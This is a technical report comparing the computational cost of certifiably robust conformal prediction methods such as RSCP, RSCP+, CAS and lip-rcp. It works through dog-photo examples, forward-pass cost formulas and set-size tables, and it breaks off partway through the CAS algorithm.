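# The computational cost of certifiably robust conformal prediction

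## Robust conformal prediction and how its cost is counted

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a machine-learning classifier to produce a set of labels rather than a single answer. The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability the user chooses beforehand, such as 90 per cent. The method works with any trained classifier and any data distribution, and takes hardly more computation than running the classifier once. Its one assumption is that new inputs come from the same source as the labelled examples used to set it up. Tampering with an input, even imperceptibly, breaks that assumption, and the guarantee no longer holds.

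Certifiably robust conformal prediction restores the coverage guarantee against every perturbation up to a stated size. The prediction sets get larger because they have to allow for any such perturbation an adversary might have made. The added computation ranges from almost nothing to about ten thousand runs of the model for every input. Methods are hard to compare on computation because papers report it differently. Some count model runs, while others count seconds. Some report the computation for one score, others for one image, and a few leave out the largest part.

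### Split conformal prediction

Almost every robust method builds on the split variant of conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples held out from training. It starts from a *non-conformity score* s(x, y), a number that is high when label y fits input x badly. For a classifier that outputs a probability f(x)_y for each label y, a common choice is s(x, y) = 1 − f(x)_y. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in two stages.

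*Calibration* happens once. The user computes the score of the true label for each of n_cal held-out examples, sorts these scores, and takes the ⌈(n_cal + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q, where 1 − α is the desired coverage and ⌈·⌉ means rounding up. *Inference* happens for each new input x. The user computes the score s(x, y) of every possible label y and keeps the labels with s(x, y) ≤ q.

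Suppose the target coverage is 80 per cent and nine calibration examples have sorted scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.30, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.81. The rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.55. Given a picture of a dog, the model assigns probabilities of 0.46 to dog, 0.42 to fox and 0.12 to wolf, so their scores are 0.54, 0.58 and 0.88. Only the score for dog is at most 0.55, so the prediction set is {dog}.

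The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the ten examples (nine old, one new) are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, then the score of the new example's true label is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks. With probability 8/10 it is among the eight smallest, so at most seven calibration scores lie below it and it cannot exceed the eighth-smallest calibration score. This holds even if the model is bad, though a bad model gives large prediction sets.

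Several papers in this field use *conformity* scores, which are high when the label fits well. These differ from nonconformity scores only in sign, so results carry over with every inequality reversed.

Most of the computation in calibration scales with the number of calibration examples. Each coverage target requires a minimum number. Nine examples are too few for 95 per cent coverage, because the formula requires the tenth smallest of nine scores, and the user can then only return every label (a *trivial set*, valid but useless). Above the minimum, more examples make coverage more stable. The guarantee is an average over inputs and over possible calibration sets, and *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) notes that the coverage from one particular calibration set follows a beta distribution. For a 90 per cent target, the standard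 deviation is about 3 percentage points with 100 examples and under half a point with 4,500. That paper calibrates on 100 to 150 examples, on the grounds that large labelled sets are unrealistic, while *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses 4,500. This difference alone may make a calibration step take thirty times as much computation in the second paper as in the first.

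### What a perturbed input breaks

Suppose someone alters the dog picture slightly, and the model now gives dog 0.43, fox 0.46 and wolf 0.11. Dog's score rises from 0.54 to 0.57, above the threshold. The set becomes {fox}, which no longer contains the true label.

The counting argument fails at its first step, because the new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank. The calibration examples are clean, but the adversary has altered the new example to raise its score's rank. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Gendler and colleagues (2022) with demonstrating this loss of coverage for perturbations of limited Euclidean length, and with the first method to repair it.

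Jeary and colleagues attacked ordinary conformal prediction, with a coverage target of 90 per cent, using projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the model's gradients towards a worse score. Very small perturbations reduced coverage slightly. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, coverage fell to 87.8 per cent at a perturbation length of 0.03. On the larger CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, it fell to 89.0 and 88.6 per cent at 0.02. In one of their regression tasks, where a network predicts the total reward of agents in a simulated game, a different gradient attack that could shift every input coordinate by 0.04 reduced coverage to 74.5 per cent.

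An attack only shows how bad things are at least, though. A cleverer adversary might do more damage, which is why this literature asks for a *certificate*, a proof that covers all perturbations of a given size. Write r for the *radius*, the largest perturbation allowed in some stated norm (several papers write ε). A method has *robust coverage* at radius r if its prediction set C_r satisfies

P[ y ∈ C_r(x̃) ] ≥ 1 − α for every x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ r,

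where x is the clean input, y its true label and x̃ the input that actually arrives. The norm is part of the claim. Most smoothing results concern the ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length). A guarantee of r = 0.25 in ℓ2 is a weaker claim than one of r = 0.25 in ℓ∞, which limits only the largest change to any one coordinate and so lets the adversary change all of them by that much at once.

The tool that delivers robust coverage in most methods is the *conservative score*, a provable lower bound on the score over all inputs within the radius:

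s̲(x, y) ≤ min of s(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The user sees only the tampered input x̃, not the clean input x. If x̃ lies within r of x, then x also lies within r of x̃, so a lower bound on the score over all inputs within r of x̃ holds at x, and s̲(x̃, y) ≤ s(x, y). Any label that would have passed the threshold on the clean input therefore passes it now. The robust set contains the whole ordinary set for the clean input, so its coverage is at least as high.

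In the example, suppose a proof shows that no perturbation within r can change any score by more than 0.05. Then subtracting 0.05 from each score of the tampered picture gives a valid conservative score.

| Label | Clean score | Score after tampering | Conservative score of tampered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog (true) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| fox | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| wolf | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
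| Set at q = 0.55 | {dog} | {fox} | {dog, fox} |

The prediction set now includes dog again, but it also includes fox. Fox would be included even if nobody had altered the picture, because its clean score of 0.58 also falls below 0.55 after the subtraction. The user therefore gets larger sets whether or not the input was attacked.

Any lower bound will do, and the choice of bound determines how much computation is needed. Minus infinity requires no computation but yields the trivial set. The exact minimum would give the smallest sets, but computing it for a neural network is usually intractable. Practical methods find bounds between these extremes by averaging the score over random noise (*randomised smoothing*), running software that bounds a network's output around a given input (*verification*), or using a network whose output provably cannot change quickly as its input changes (*Lipschitz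 bounds*).

### Two places to pay

The correction can go on either side of the comparison between score and threshold.

*Test-time correction* leaves calibration unchanged. For each new input, the user computes a conservative score for every label and compares it with the ordinary threshold q, as in the table. This requires K × n_test lower bounds for K labels and n_test inputs.

With *calibration-time correction*, the user instead computes an upper bound on the score that an adversary could give each calibration example, and takes the threshold from these bounds. New inputs then need only their ordinary scores. The proof slightly modifies the counting argument. The worst-case scores of the n_cal + 1 clean examples are exchangeable, so the new example's worst-case score falls below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. Its actual score is no larger, whatever the adversary did, so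 it falls below the threshold with at least the same probability. Calibration involves only true labels, so the number of bounds is n_cal, with no factor of K.

Zargarbashi and colleagues timed both arrangements for their method CAS (CDF-aware sets, where CDF means cumulative distribution function) on CIFAR-10, using 204 calibration images, 100 test images and 10,000 random noisy copies of each image. Test-time correction needed 1,000 bounds and took 3.08 seconds in total, while calibration-time correction needed 204 bounds and took 0.94 seconds. The gap would widen with more test images or more classes. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, test-time correction needs a thousand bounds for a single image.

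Running the model on 10,000 copies of each of 204 images takes about two million forward passes, but the reported time for that calibration step is 0.15 seconds. No single graphics processor runs a 110-layer network at 13 million images a second, so the timing almost certainly starts after the model has produced its outputs. The totals compare the time needed to compute the bounds, as intended, but they don't show how long CAS takes to run in full.

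Calibration-time correction removes the bounds from inference, but not the passes needed to compute the ordinary score. In CAS, that score is an average over thousands of noisy copies, so inference still takes thousands of passes. Inference takes as little computation as in standard conformal prediction only when the ordinary score needs a single pass, as it does with verification.

Calibration-time correction also fixes the radius in advance. Jeary and colleagues point out that test-time correction lets a user choose different radii for different inputs, while calibration-time correction would require recalibrating whenever the radius changed.

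If the bound shifts every score by the same constant, correcting at calibration time and correcting at test time give identical sets. In the example, raising all calibration scores by 0.05 has the same effect as lowering all test scores by 0.05. The eighth calibration score becomes 0.60, and the uncorrected test scores of 0.57 and 0.54 both pass. Massena and colleagues use a Lipschitz bound that is the same everywhere, so their method has no separate calibration-time and test-time versions.

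### A formula for the total

The natural unit of cost is the *forward pass*, one evaluation of the model on one input, which takes a time t_f. The whole bill is then

T_total = T_prep + n_cal × c_cal + n_test × c_test,

where T_prep covers whatever the model needs beforehand (special training, mostly), c_cal is the cost per calibration example and c_test the cost per test input. For ordinary conformal prediction c_cal and c_test are both t_f, and T_prep is zero if the model already exists.

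The weights in this sum depend on how long the system stays in service. A smoothing method with n_mc = 1,024 noisy copies per input and 4,500 calibration examples needs 4.6 million passes for calibration. Inference on a benchmark with 5,000 test images takes a similar number, 5.1 million. If the same system answers ten million queries, inference takes over ten billion passes, and calibration accounts for less than 0.05% of the total. Published benchmarks mostly have test sets of a few thousand images, so they overstate the weight of calibration for anyone running a service and understate the gain from moving work from inference to calibration.

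Calibration has to be repeated when the model changes, because all n_cal examples need new scores. The same is true when the radius changes, if the correction is applied during calibration. A new coverage level normally needs no new scores, since it only means reading a different rank from the same sorted list, but smoothing methods that set aside part of α for sampling error need some recomputation.

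#### Per score, per input, per label

One forward pass of a classifier yields the probabilities of all K labels, so computing their ordinary scores takes one pass and trivial arithmetic, and a figure "per score" is in practice a figure per input. A verifier typically bounds every output of the network in one run, so its computation is also counted per input. CAS, however, needs a separate bound for each label, because each label's scores are spread differently over the noisy copies. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) prove in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* that their method BinCP needs only one certificate in total, whereas earlier smoothing methods certify every calibration or test point.

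The papers differ in how they write the total cost. The CAS paper (Zargarbashi and colleagues) gives the cost of a test input as the number of classes *times* the time for the noisy copies *times* the time for a bound. Read literally, this multiplies one duration by another, but the algorithm's cost is a sum. It runs the model on the noisy copies once, collects the scores of all labels from the same passes, and then computes K bounds. This takes n_mc × t_f + K × t_b, where t_b is the time for one bound. Sorting each label's samples takes a little longer when there are more of them, but that is only arithmetic on stored numbers.

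*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025), a later paper by the same three authors, supports this. It gives the calibration cost of earlier smoothing methods as a sum, at best n_mc × n_cal × t_f plus the time for the certificate, and the cost for each test input as n_mc × t_f. It also reports that everything except the forward passes is negligible in its experiments. Because the terms are added rather than multiplied, a user with 1,000 copies and 10 labels should budget for 1,001 passes if a bound takes a tenth as long as a forward pass.

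#### Memory, work and waiting time

Massena and colleagues estimate that smoothing uses n_mc times the memory of a plain forward pass at inference. This is true when all the noisy copies go through the network together. A user can also process the copies in batches and keep only the scores, which reduces memory use to that of one batch but takes longer.

The total work is the same either way. The single-sample paper gives a sense of scale. On an H100 graphics processor, Zargarbashi and colleagues estimate 33 seconds for a thousand ImageNet images with one pass each, on a pipeline that first removes noise with a diffusion model and then classifies with a vision transformer. With 128 noisy copies the estimate is 71 minutes. Per image that is 33 milliseconds against 4.3 seconds of processor time. Someone with 128 such processors could spread the copies out and still answer in roughly 33 milliseconds,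 so a tight deadline does not by itself rule smoothing out. But the 4.3 seconds remain on the bill, and a busy service that already fills its processors has no idle ones to spread the copies over. (The authors scaled these figures from one experimental run on the assumption that cost grows linearly, so the figures cannot serve as evidence that it does.)

#### Where the meter starts

A reported speed-up also depends on which computations it leaves out. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports the speed-up both with and without the passes needed to pick the label. It certifies single predictions rather than prediction sets, but the same counting applies. In its ImageNet set-up, randomised smoothing takes 2,000 passes per image, 50 to pick the label and 1,950 to certify it. The paper's alternative certificate needs one pass, but its guarantee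 is weaker and holds on average over inputs. Counting certification alone, this is a 1,950-fold speed-up. The user still has to pick the label, however, so the total falls from 2,000 passes to 51, and the speed-up to use when budgeting compute is 39-fold.

### The published complexity table

Massena and colleagues tabulate the time complexity per non-conformity score of five methods. RSCP (randomly smoothed conformal prediction) is the original method of Gendler and colleagues. VRCP-I and VRCP-C, both from Jeary and colleagues, use verification at inference and at calibration respectively. Massena and colleagues' own method, lip-rcp, uses Lipschitz bounds. The two right-hand columns express each entry in the units of the cost formula.

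| Method | Calibration, as published | Inference, as published | Cost per calibration example | Cost per test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP | O(n_mc) | O(n_mc) | n_mc × t_f | n_mc × t_f |
| CAS | O(n_mc) | O(n_mc × t_b) | n_mc × t_f | n_mc × t_f + K × t_b |
| VRCP-I | O(1) | O(t_v) | t_f | t_v |
| VRCP-C | O(t_v) | O(1) | t_v | t_f |
| lip-rcp | O(1) | O(1) | t_f | t_f |

The symbols are these:

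- n_mc is the number of noisy copies of an input on which the model runs.
- t_b is the time for one CAS bound.
- t_v is the time a verifier takes to bound the network's output around one input.
- K is the number of labels.
- O(·) means "grows in proportion to, up to a constant factor", and O(1) means that the cost grows with none of these quantities.

The CAS row gives the cost of correcting at test time. Correcting at calibration instead removes the K bounds from inference and adds one bound per example to the calibration column. The product n_mc × t_b probably comes from the formula in the CAS paper, which is open to the same objection. The table also omits the single-sample method, published the same year, so the remark that lip-rcp alone has constant time at both stages covers only the five methods listed.

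The table is useful and correctly shows where each method spends its time, but it cannot rank the methods because its entries are in different units. n_mc is a count and t_v is a duration, and which method takes longer depends on the network and the verifier. Jeary and colleagues timed verification and smoothing on their own hardware. On their CIFAR-10 network, the verifier took about 0.5 seconds per image and the smoothed scores took about 0.09. On their larger CIFAR-100 network, the verifier took 7.2 seconds, eighty times as long as smoothing. On TinyImageNet, with the largest network of the three, they switched to a faster verifier with looser bounds, which took 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.24 for smoothing.

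The entry O(n_mc) covers just as wide a range. The user chooses the number of copies, and using fewer makes the sets larger because the method has to allow for more sampling error. According to Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, earlier smoothing methods need around 10,000 copies per point for sets of acceptable size, while BinCP needs 150 on CIFAR-10. Both are O(n_mc), but the earlier methods take nearly seventy times as much computation. Too few copies can make the result useless. When Massena and colleagues ran CAS with 64 copies on a network trained for noisy images, every prediction set on the test data contained all ten labels.

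### What O(1) leaves out

An entry of O(1) in this table means one forward pass plus negligible arithmetic. For these methods, *constant time* means that the computation needs no solver and does not grow with the precision the user wants, but it still takes longer for larger models. Zargarbashi and colleagues estimate that on an H100, one pass takes about 1.1 milliseconds per image through the CIFAR-10 pipeline and about 33 milliseconds through the ImageNet pipeline, roughly thirty times as long.

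The value of t_f also differs between rows, because the methods run on different networks. Massena and colleagues tested VRCP on small networks built for verification, CAS on a ResNet-50 (a standard image classifier with 50 layers), and lip-rcp on their own Lipschitz-constrained networks, so that each method had a model that suited it. This is fair to the methods, since a verifier would have been slow on a large network and its bounds would have been loose. But two entries of O(1) can therefore differ by a large factor in seconds, and a user who already has a model cannot simply look it up in the table.

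The largest omission from a table of compute per score is T_prep, so the table does not count training. In its recommended form, lip-rcp depends on networks whose layers keep the Lipschitz constant at 1, so a user with an ordinary pretrained classifier has to train a new one. Massena and colleagues report that constrained training takes 20 per cent longer than unconstrained training for a small test network with batches of 1,024 images, 10 per cent longer with batches of 2,048, and 9.6 per cent longer for their TinyImageNet model. For a user who would not otherwise have trained a network, the added time is the full training run. Smoothing has a milder training requirement, since the models in the CAS experiments were all trained on noisy data. After training, the constrained layers can usually be exported as ordinary weights, and a forward pass then takes the same compute as in an unconstrained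 network of the same design.

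## RSCP and RSCP+: averaging the score over many noisy copies

Randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP) replaces the score of an input with an average over many noisy copies of that input. Whatever the model, this average changes slowly as the input changes, and a simple formula gives the largest possible change. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) used that formula to build robust prediction sets. Almost all the computation goes into the average rather than the formula, and the amount depends on how many copies the user needs to make the sampling error small enough.

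### The algorithm

RSCP works with any non-conformity score between 0 and 1, such as 1 − f(x)_y. It has four steps.

1. Draw n_mc noise vectors, taking every coordinate from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add each vector to the input x.
2. Run the model on all n_mc copies and, for each label, average the scores.
3. Apply Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function Φ of the standard normal distribution. This turns an average of 0.5 into 0 and an average of 0.975 into about 1.96.
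4. For calibration examples, take the threshold from the results for the true labels, as usual. For a new input, subtract r/σ from the result for each label and keep the labels that are then at or below the threshold.

Gendler and colleagues add r/σ to the threshold instead, which gives identical sets.

With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.125, the shift is 0.5. Suppose the scores in the dog example are averages over very many noisy copies, and the threshold is still 0.55. Applying Φ⁻¹ changes the threshold to 0.126 and the tampered scores of 0.57 for dog, 0.54 for fox and 0.89 for wolf to 0.176, 0.100 and 1.227. Subtracting the shift from the scores gives −0.324, −0.400 and 0.727. Only the first two are below 0.126, so the set is {dog, fox}. This is the same as raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.734 on the original scale.

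### Why the correction is free

The subtraction is valid because the transformed average is *1/σ-Lipschitz*, meaning that moving the input by a distance r changes the transformed average by at most r/σ. Gendler and colleagues take this result from Salman and colleagues' earlier work on certified classifiers.

Let p be the average score over infinitely many noisy copies of the clean input. An adversary who moves the input by r moves every noisy copy by r too. To bound how far the average can rise, Zargarbashi and colleagues consider every function with values between 0 and 1 whose average over noisy copies of the clean input is p. The real score is one of these functions, so its average can't rise by more than the largest rise among them.

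The worst function is 1 wherever the moved cloud is dense relative to the original cloud, and 0 elsewhere. Two Gaussian clouds of equal width differ only along the direction of the move, and the ratio of their densities grows steadily in that direction. The worst function is therefore 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Before the move, a share p of the copies lies on the side where the function is 1. After the move, the share is

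Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both shares leaves a difference of exactly r/σ. With r/σ = 0.5, an average of 0.5 can rise to at most 0.69, and an average of 0.9 to at most 0.96. Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0 and 1 so that both changes become 0.5, so one constant works for every input.

This argument doesn't depend on the model, so it holds even for a network whose raw scores change abruptly, and it doesn't require inspecting the weights or running a solver. But the bound is often loose, because a real network is unlikely to be the worst-case function. The bound also uses only the average of the scores from the n_mc passes, while CAS and BinCP use more information from the same samples.

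A larger σ makes the shift smaller, but the model has to classify noisier images. Gendler and colleagues trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks at matching noise levels. Accuracy fell from 89.9 per cent without noise to 75.2 per cent at σ = 0.25, 63.8 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 48.0 per cent at σ = 1. They found that σ = 2r worked well on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Training on noisy images is almost necessary, because with a network trained only on clean images, their prediction sets contained nine of the ten CIFAR-10 labels on average.

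### The gap in the original guarantee

The Lipschitz property holds for the exact average, which nobody can compute for a neural network, so RSCP averages over n_mc sampled copies instead. For scores between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of an average over 256 copies can be as large as 0.031, so two runs on the same image may give noticeably different values. A tampered input's score can therefore exceed its clean version's by more than r/σ.

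Gendler and colleagues left a bound on this error to future work. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the guarantee is invalid without one. If we put an error bar around every calibration score, all the error bars have to hold at once, because the threshold depends on the whole calibration set. With 10,000 calibration examples and error bars that each hold independently with probability 0.999, the probability that all of them hold is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005.

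The flaw is in the proof, and attacks have not exposed it. Gendler and colleagues set a coverage target of 90 per cent and attacked CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of length 0.125. Coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell to 27.3 per cent. With a noise-trained network and averaged scores, but no r/σ correction, coverage was 86.8 per cent. The full method stayed above 90 per cent, and using more than 64 copies barely changed its coverage or set size. A user who only wants resistance to known attacks could reasonably use the method as it is, but a certificate has to account for the sampling error.

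### How RSCP+ repairs it

RSCP+, the corrected method of Yan and colleagues, uses the sampled average itself as the score. Conformal prediction allows random scores as long as clean calibration and test inputs are scored in the same way. The sampled average of the clean test input therefore falls at or below the threshold with the usual probability, and no calibration example needs an error bar.

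It remains to connect the clean input's sampled average, which the user never sees, to the tampered input's sampled average, which the user has. The proof does this in three steps:

- The exact average at the clean input exceeds the sampled one by at most h, except with probability β.
- The exact average at the tampered input exceeds the exact average at the clean input by at most r/σ, measured after Φ⁻¹. This always holds.
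- The sampled average at the tampered input exceeds the exact one by at most h, except with probability β.

The margin h comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of bounded random numbers can stray from its expected value:

h = √( ln(1/β) / (2 n_mc) ).

The two exceptions use up 2β of the permitted error, so the user takes the threshold q at level 1 − α + 2β instead of 1 − α. Write m̂(x̃, y) for the sampled average of label y at the input that arrives. RSCP+ keeps y if

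m̂(x̃, y) − h ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(q + h) + r/σ ).

The calculation includes only two error bars, however large the calibration set. The change of level has a minor effect, far smaller than that of the two margins. With 4,750 calibration examples, a 90 per cent target and β = 0.001, it moves the threshold from the 4,276th smallest score to the 4,286th.

Yan and colleagues also give a refinement for the margin on the left-hand side. The user has n_mc scores for the tampered input and can measure their variance V. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which takes the variance into account, then gives a margin of

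√( 2V ln(2/β) / n_mc ) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(n_mc − 1)).

At β = 0.001 and 256 copies, this term is 0.070 if all copies have the same score, while h is 0.116. It is smaller than h only if the standard deviation of the scores is below about 0.19. With 10,000 copies and a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 0.006, while h is 0.019. The margin next to q must remain a Hoeffding term, because nobody can sample around the unseen clean input to measure the variance there.

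### How the margin inflates the sets

The margin h enters twice, once on each side of the comparison. Moving both to the threshold side gives an effective threshold of Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + h) + r/σ) + h. The table below shows the effect for β = 0.001 and r/σ = 0.5, with Hoeffding margins on both sides. The third column keeps q at 0.55, as in the dog example. The last column gives the smallest q at which the effective threshold reaches 1. No score can exceed 1, so every label is certain to pass at that q or above.

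| Copies per input | Margin h | Effective threshold if q = 0.55 | Every label passes from q = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.232 | above 1 | 0.36 |
| 256 | 0.116 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 4,096 | 0.029 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| no sampling error | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |

With 256 copies, wolf's score of 0.89 passes, and the set contains all three labels. With 1,024 copies, wolf drops out.

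Halving the margin takes four times as many copies, and a margin of 0.01 would take about 35,000 per input. Adjusting β helps little. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 reduces the margin at 256 copies from 0.116 to 0.095, but uses up 2 percentage points of the permitted error instead of 0.2. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with bounded sensitivity, lists the extra computation needed for greater confidence among the drawbacks of smoothing. In RSCP+ this effect is mild, since lowering β from 0.001 to 0.0001 takes only a third more copies for the same margin.

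Yan and colleagues tested RSCP+ with 256 copies, σ = 2r and a 90 per cent target, at r = 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and r = 0.25 on ImageNet. With the ordinary score 1 − f(x)_y, every prediction set contained all the labels (10, 100 and 1,000 respectively). Sets from the uncorrected RSCP had averaged 2.1, 14.3 and 16.6 labels on attacked images. Judging from the table, this may be because the 90th-percentile score was too high. A CIFAR-10 network at this noise level misclassifies about a quarter of the images, so that score is probably well above 0.64.

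### Post-training transformation

To get useful sets from 256 copies, Yan and colleagues change the base score before averaging it. Raising the threshold adds unnecessary coverage when many scores lie just above it. Their *post-training transformation* (PTT) spreads out the scores near the threshold, so raising the threshold by the same amount passes fewer of them.

PTT needs a further set of labelled examples, separate from the calibration set (500 in the experiments). It first replaces each score by its rank u among the scores of these held-out examples, as a fraction between 0 and 1. It then applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

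1 / (1 + e^(−(u − c)/T)).

The user sets c to the target coverage (here 0.9) and T to a small number (here 1/400). Ranks below 0.89 then become nearly 0, and ranks above 0.91 become nearly 1. The average over noisy copies is therefore close to the share of copies on which the label's score is above the 90th percentile. The transformed scores still lie between 0 and 1, so the same Lipschitz argument applies.

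The paper's main text recommends a small T, but an appendix concludes that T should be large. The appendix derivation omits an inversion. The slope that PTT is meant to reduce is 4T, not 1/(4T), so T should be small, as it was in the experiments.

PTT requires no training. It adds a rank lookup for every copy and label, which lengthened score computation by about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The lookup time does not depend on the size of the model. Jeary and colleagues note that PTT is not guaranteed to make sets smaller and that its success often depends on how well the held-out sample represents the calibration data. This is plausible given the settings above, because with 500 examples neighbouring ranks are 0.002 apart, so about ten examples determine where the curve rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Yan and colleagues constructed an artificial case in which PTT made the sets slightly larger,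 from 0.525 labels to 0.529, but did not see this happen on real data.

### Robust conformal training

*Robust conformal training* (RCT) changes the model instead. Yan and colleagues reset the last layer of a trained network and retrain only that layer for 150 epochs. Each training step simulates RSCP on a batch. It computes a threshold from one part of the batch, raises it by r/σ, and uses it to build prediction sets for the other part. The loss penalises large sets and sets that miss the true label. Sorting and thresholding have no useful gradients, so RCT replaces them with smooth approximations. It also averages over eight noisy copies of each training image.

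This took about 95 minutes for CIFAR-10 on two V100 graphics processors, compared with 50 minutes for an earlier form of conformal training without noise. The user must choose a batch size, a learning rate, a temperature for the smooth approximations, a weight for the size penalty and the set size at which that penalty begins. Inference takes no longer than before. The noise in training seems to be essential, since the earlier form made RSCP's sets 66 per cent larger than they were without conformal training.

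The next table shows average set sizes for RSCP+ with 256 copies. APS (adaptive prediction sets), a common alternative score, adds up the probabilities of all labels the model ranks above y, plus a random fraction of y's own probability.

| Data and base score | RSCP+ alone | With PTT | With PTT and RCT | With PTT and Bernstein margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 − f(x)_y | 10 | 2.29 | 2.29 | – |
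| CIFAR-10, APS | 10 | 2.69 | 2.82 | – |
| CIFAR-100, 1 − f(x)_y | 100 | 26.1 | 18.3 | – |
| CIFAR-100, APS | 100 | 22.0 | 20.0 | – |
| ImageNet, 1 − f(x)_y | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 59.1 |
| ImageNet, APS | 1,000 | 94.7 | – | 70.9 |

PTT accounts for most of the recovery. RSCP+ alone still gave trivial sets when the 500 held-out examples were added to its calibration set, so the extra labelled data does not explain the improvement. RCT helped on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10, where it made the APS sets slightly larger. Yan and colleagues did not try it on ImageNet. For most users, PTT with the Bernstein margin is the better starting point, since both work with an existing noise-trained model.

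The Bernstein margin has a large effect on ImageNet, probably because each image has many candidate labels that are clearly wrong. After PTT, such a label scores close to 1 on every copy, so its variance is almost zero. It enters the prediction set if the right-hand side of the comparison is at least 0.884 with a Hoeffding margin, or at least 0.930 with a Bernstein margin. If the right-hand side lies between these values, switching from Hoeffding to Bernstein removes hundreds of labels from the set.

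### Passes, set sizes and trivial sets

RSCP and RSCP+ take n_mc forward passes per input, at both calibration and inference. The sizes in the next table are for PTT with the score 1 − f(x)_y, and the ImageNet column also uses the Bernstein margin. The calibration column is for the 4,750 examples in the CIFAR experiments.

| Passes per input | Calibration passes (CIFAR) | CIFAR-10 set size | CIFAR-100 set size | ImageNet set size |
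|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.6 million | – | 39.95 | 1,000 |
| 256 | 1.2 million | 2.29 | 26.06 | 59.12 |
| 512 | 2.4 million | 2.09 | 13.60 | 19.68 |
| 1,024 | 4.9 million | 1.95 | 12.43 | 10.34 |
| 2,048 | 9.7 million | 1.87 | – | – |
| 4,096 | 19.5 million | 1.82 | – | – |

On ImageNet, going from 256 copies to 1,024 makes the sets almost six times smaller, and calibrating on the experiment's 24,750 images then takes 25 million passes. On CIFAR-10, going from 1,024 to 4,096 removes only 0.14 labels from the average set, and few applications would justify the 3,072 extra passes per input.

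With too few noisy copies, the method returns trivial sets, which contain every label, and the set size can change abruptly as copies are added. On ImageNet, the sets contained all 1,000 labels with 128 copies but averaged 59 labels with 256. The standard deviation of the latter over 50 random splits of the data was 136, which Yan and colleagues attribute to a trivial result among the 50. The figures are consistent with one split returning all 1,000 labels and the other 49 averaging about 40. Coverage does not reveal such failures, so users should check how often the method returns every label, as well as the average set size.

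Using more copies does not stop prediction sets from growing large at large radii. With 256 copies, PTT, the Bernstein margin and σ = 2r, CIFAR-10 sets grew from 2.15 labels at r = 0.125 to 3.27 at r = 0.25 and 5.56 at r = 0.5. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 10,000 copies and a different correction for sampling error, and in their experiments RSCP still returned almost all ten labels at large radii.

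The best σ also depends on whether the user corrects for sampling error. At r = 0.125 with PTT, the uncorrected method gave its smallest sets at σ = 0.125, averaging 1.62 labels. With the correction, σ = 0.125 gave 3.34 labels on average and σ = 0.25 gave 2.15, so σ is best tuned with the correction in place.

Yan and colleagues use the same number of copies at both stages, but their proof does not require it. The margin next to q depends only on the number of copies per calibration example, and the other margin depends only on the number at inference. In the dog example, using 10,000 copies at calibration and 256 at inference would lower the effective threshold from 0.94 to 0.87, which is enough to exclude wolf. With 4,750 calibration examples, calibration would take 47.5 million passes, but it only has to be done once. Ten million queries at 256 passes each would take 2.56 billion, so calibration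 would add less than 2 per cent to that.

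## CAS and BinCP: smaller sets from fewer samples

RSCP+ runs the model on hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of an input but uses little more than each label's average score. Two later methods make better use of the noisy scores. CAS uses their whole distribution, which gives a tighter bound on what an adversary can achieve. BinCP converts each score to a binary value and proves the same guarantee from far fewer copies. Both papers use conformity scores, whereas this report uses nonconformity scores, so the formulas below reverse the direction of the published ones.

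### How CAS bounds a score

Suppose the dog picture has a fourth possible label, jackal, whose noisy scores average 0.70. With r/σ = 0.5, RSCP's lower bound on the clean average is 0.51. That is below the threshold of 0.55, so jackal enters the set. The bound has to be this low because the average could come from scores of 1 on 70 per cent of the copies and 0 on the rest.

Now suppose we also know that half of the copies score 0.6 and half score 0.8. Moving the cloud of copies can only change how many copies get each score. The share scoring 0.8 can drop from 0.50 to 0.31 at the lowest, so the average cannot fall below 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.31 = 0.66, and jackal stays out of the set.

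CAS does this for an arbitrary distribution. For a new input, the steps are:

1. Draw n_mc noisy copies, run the model on each once, and store the scores of all labels.
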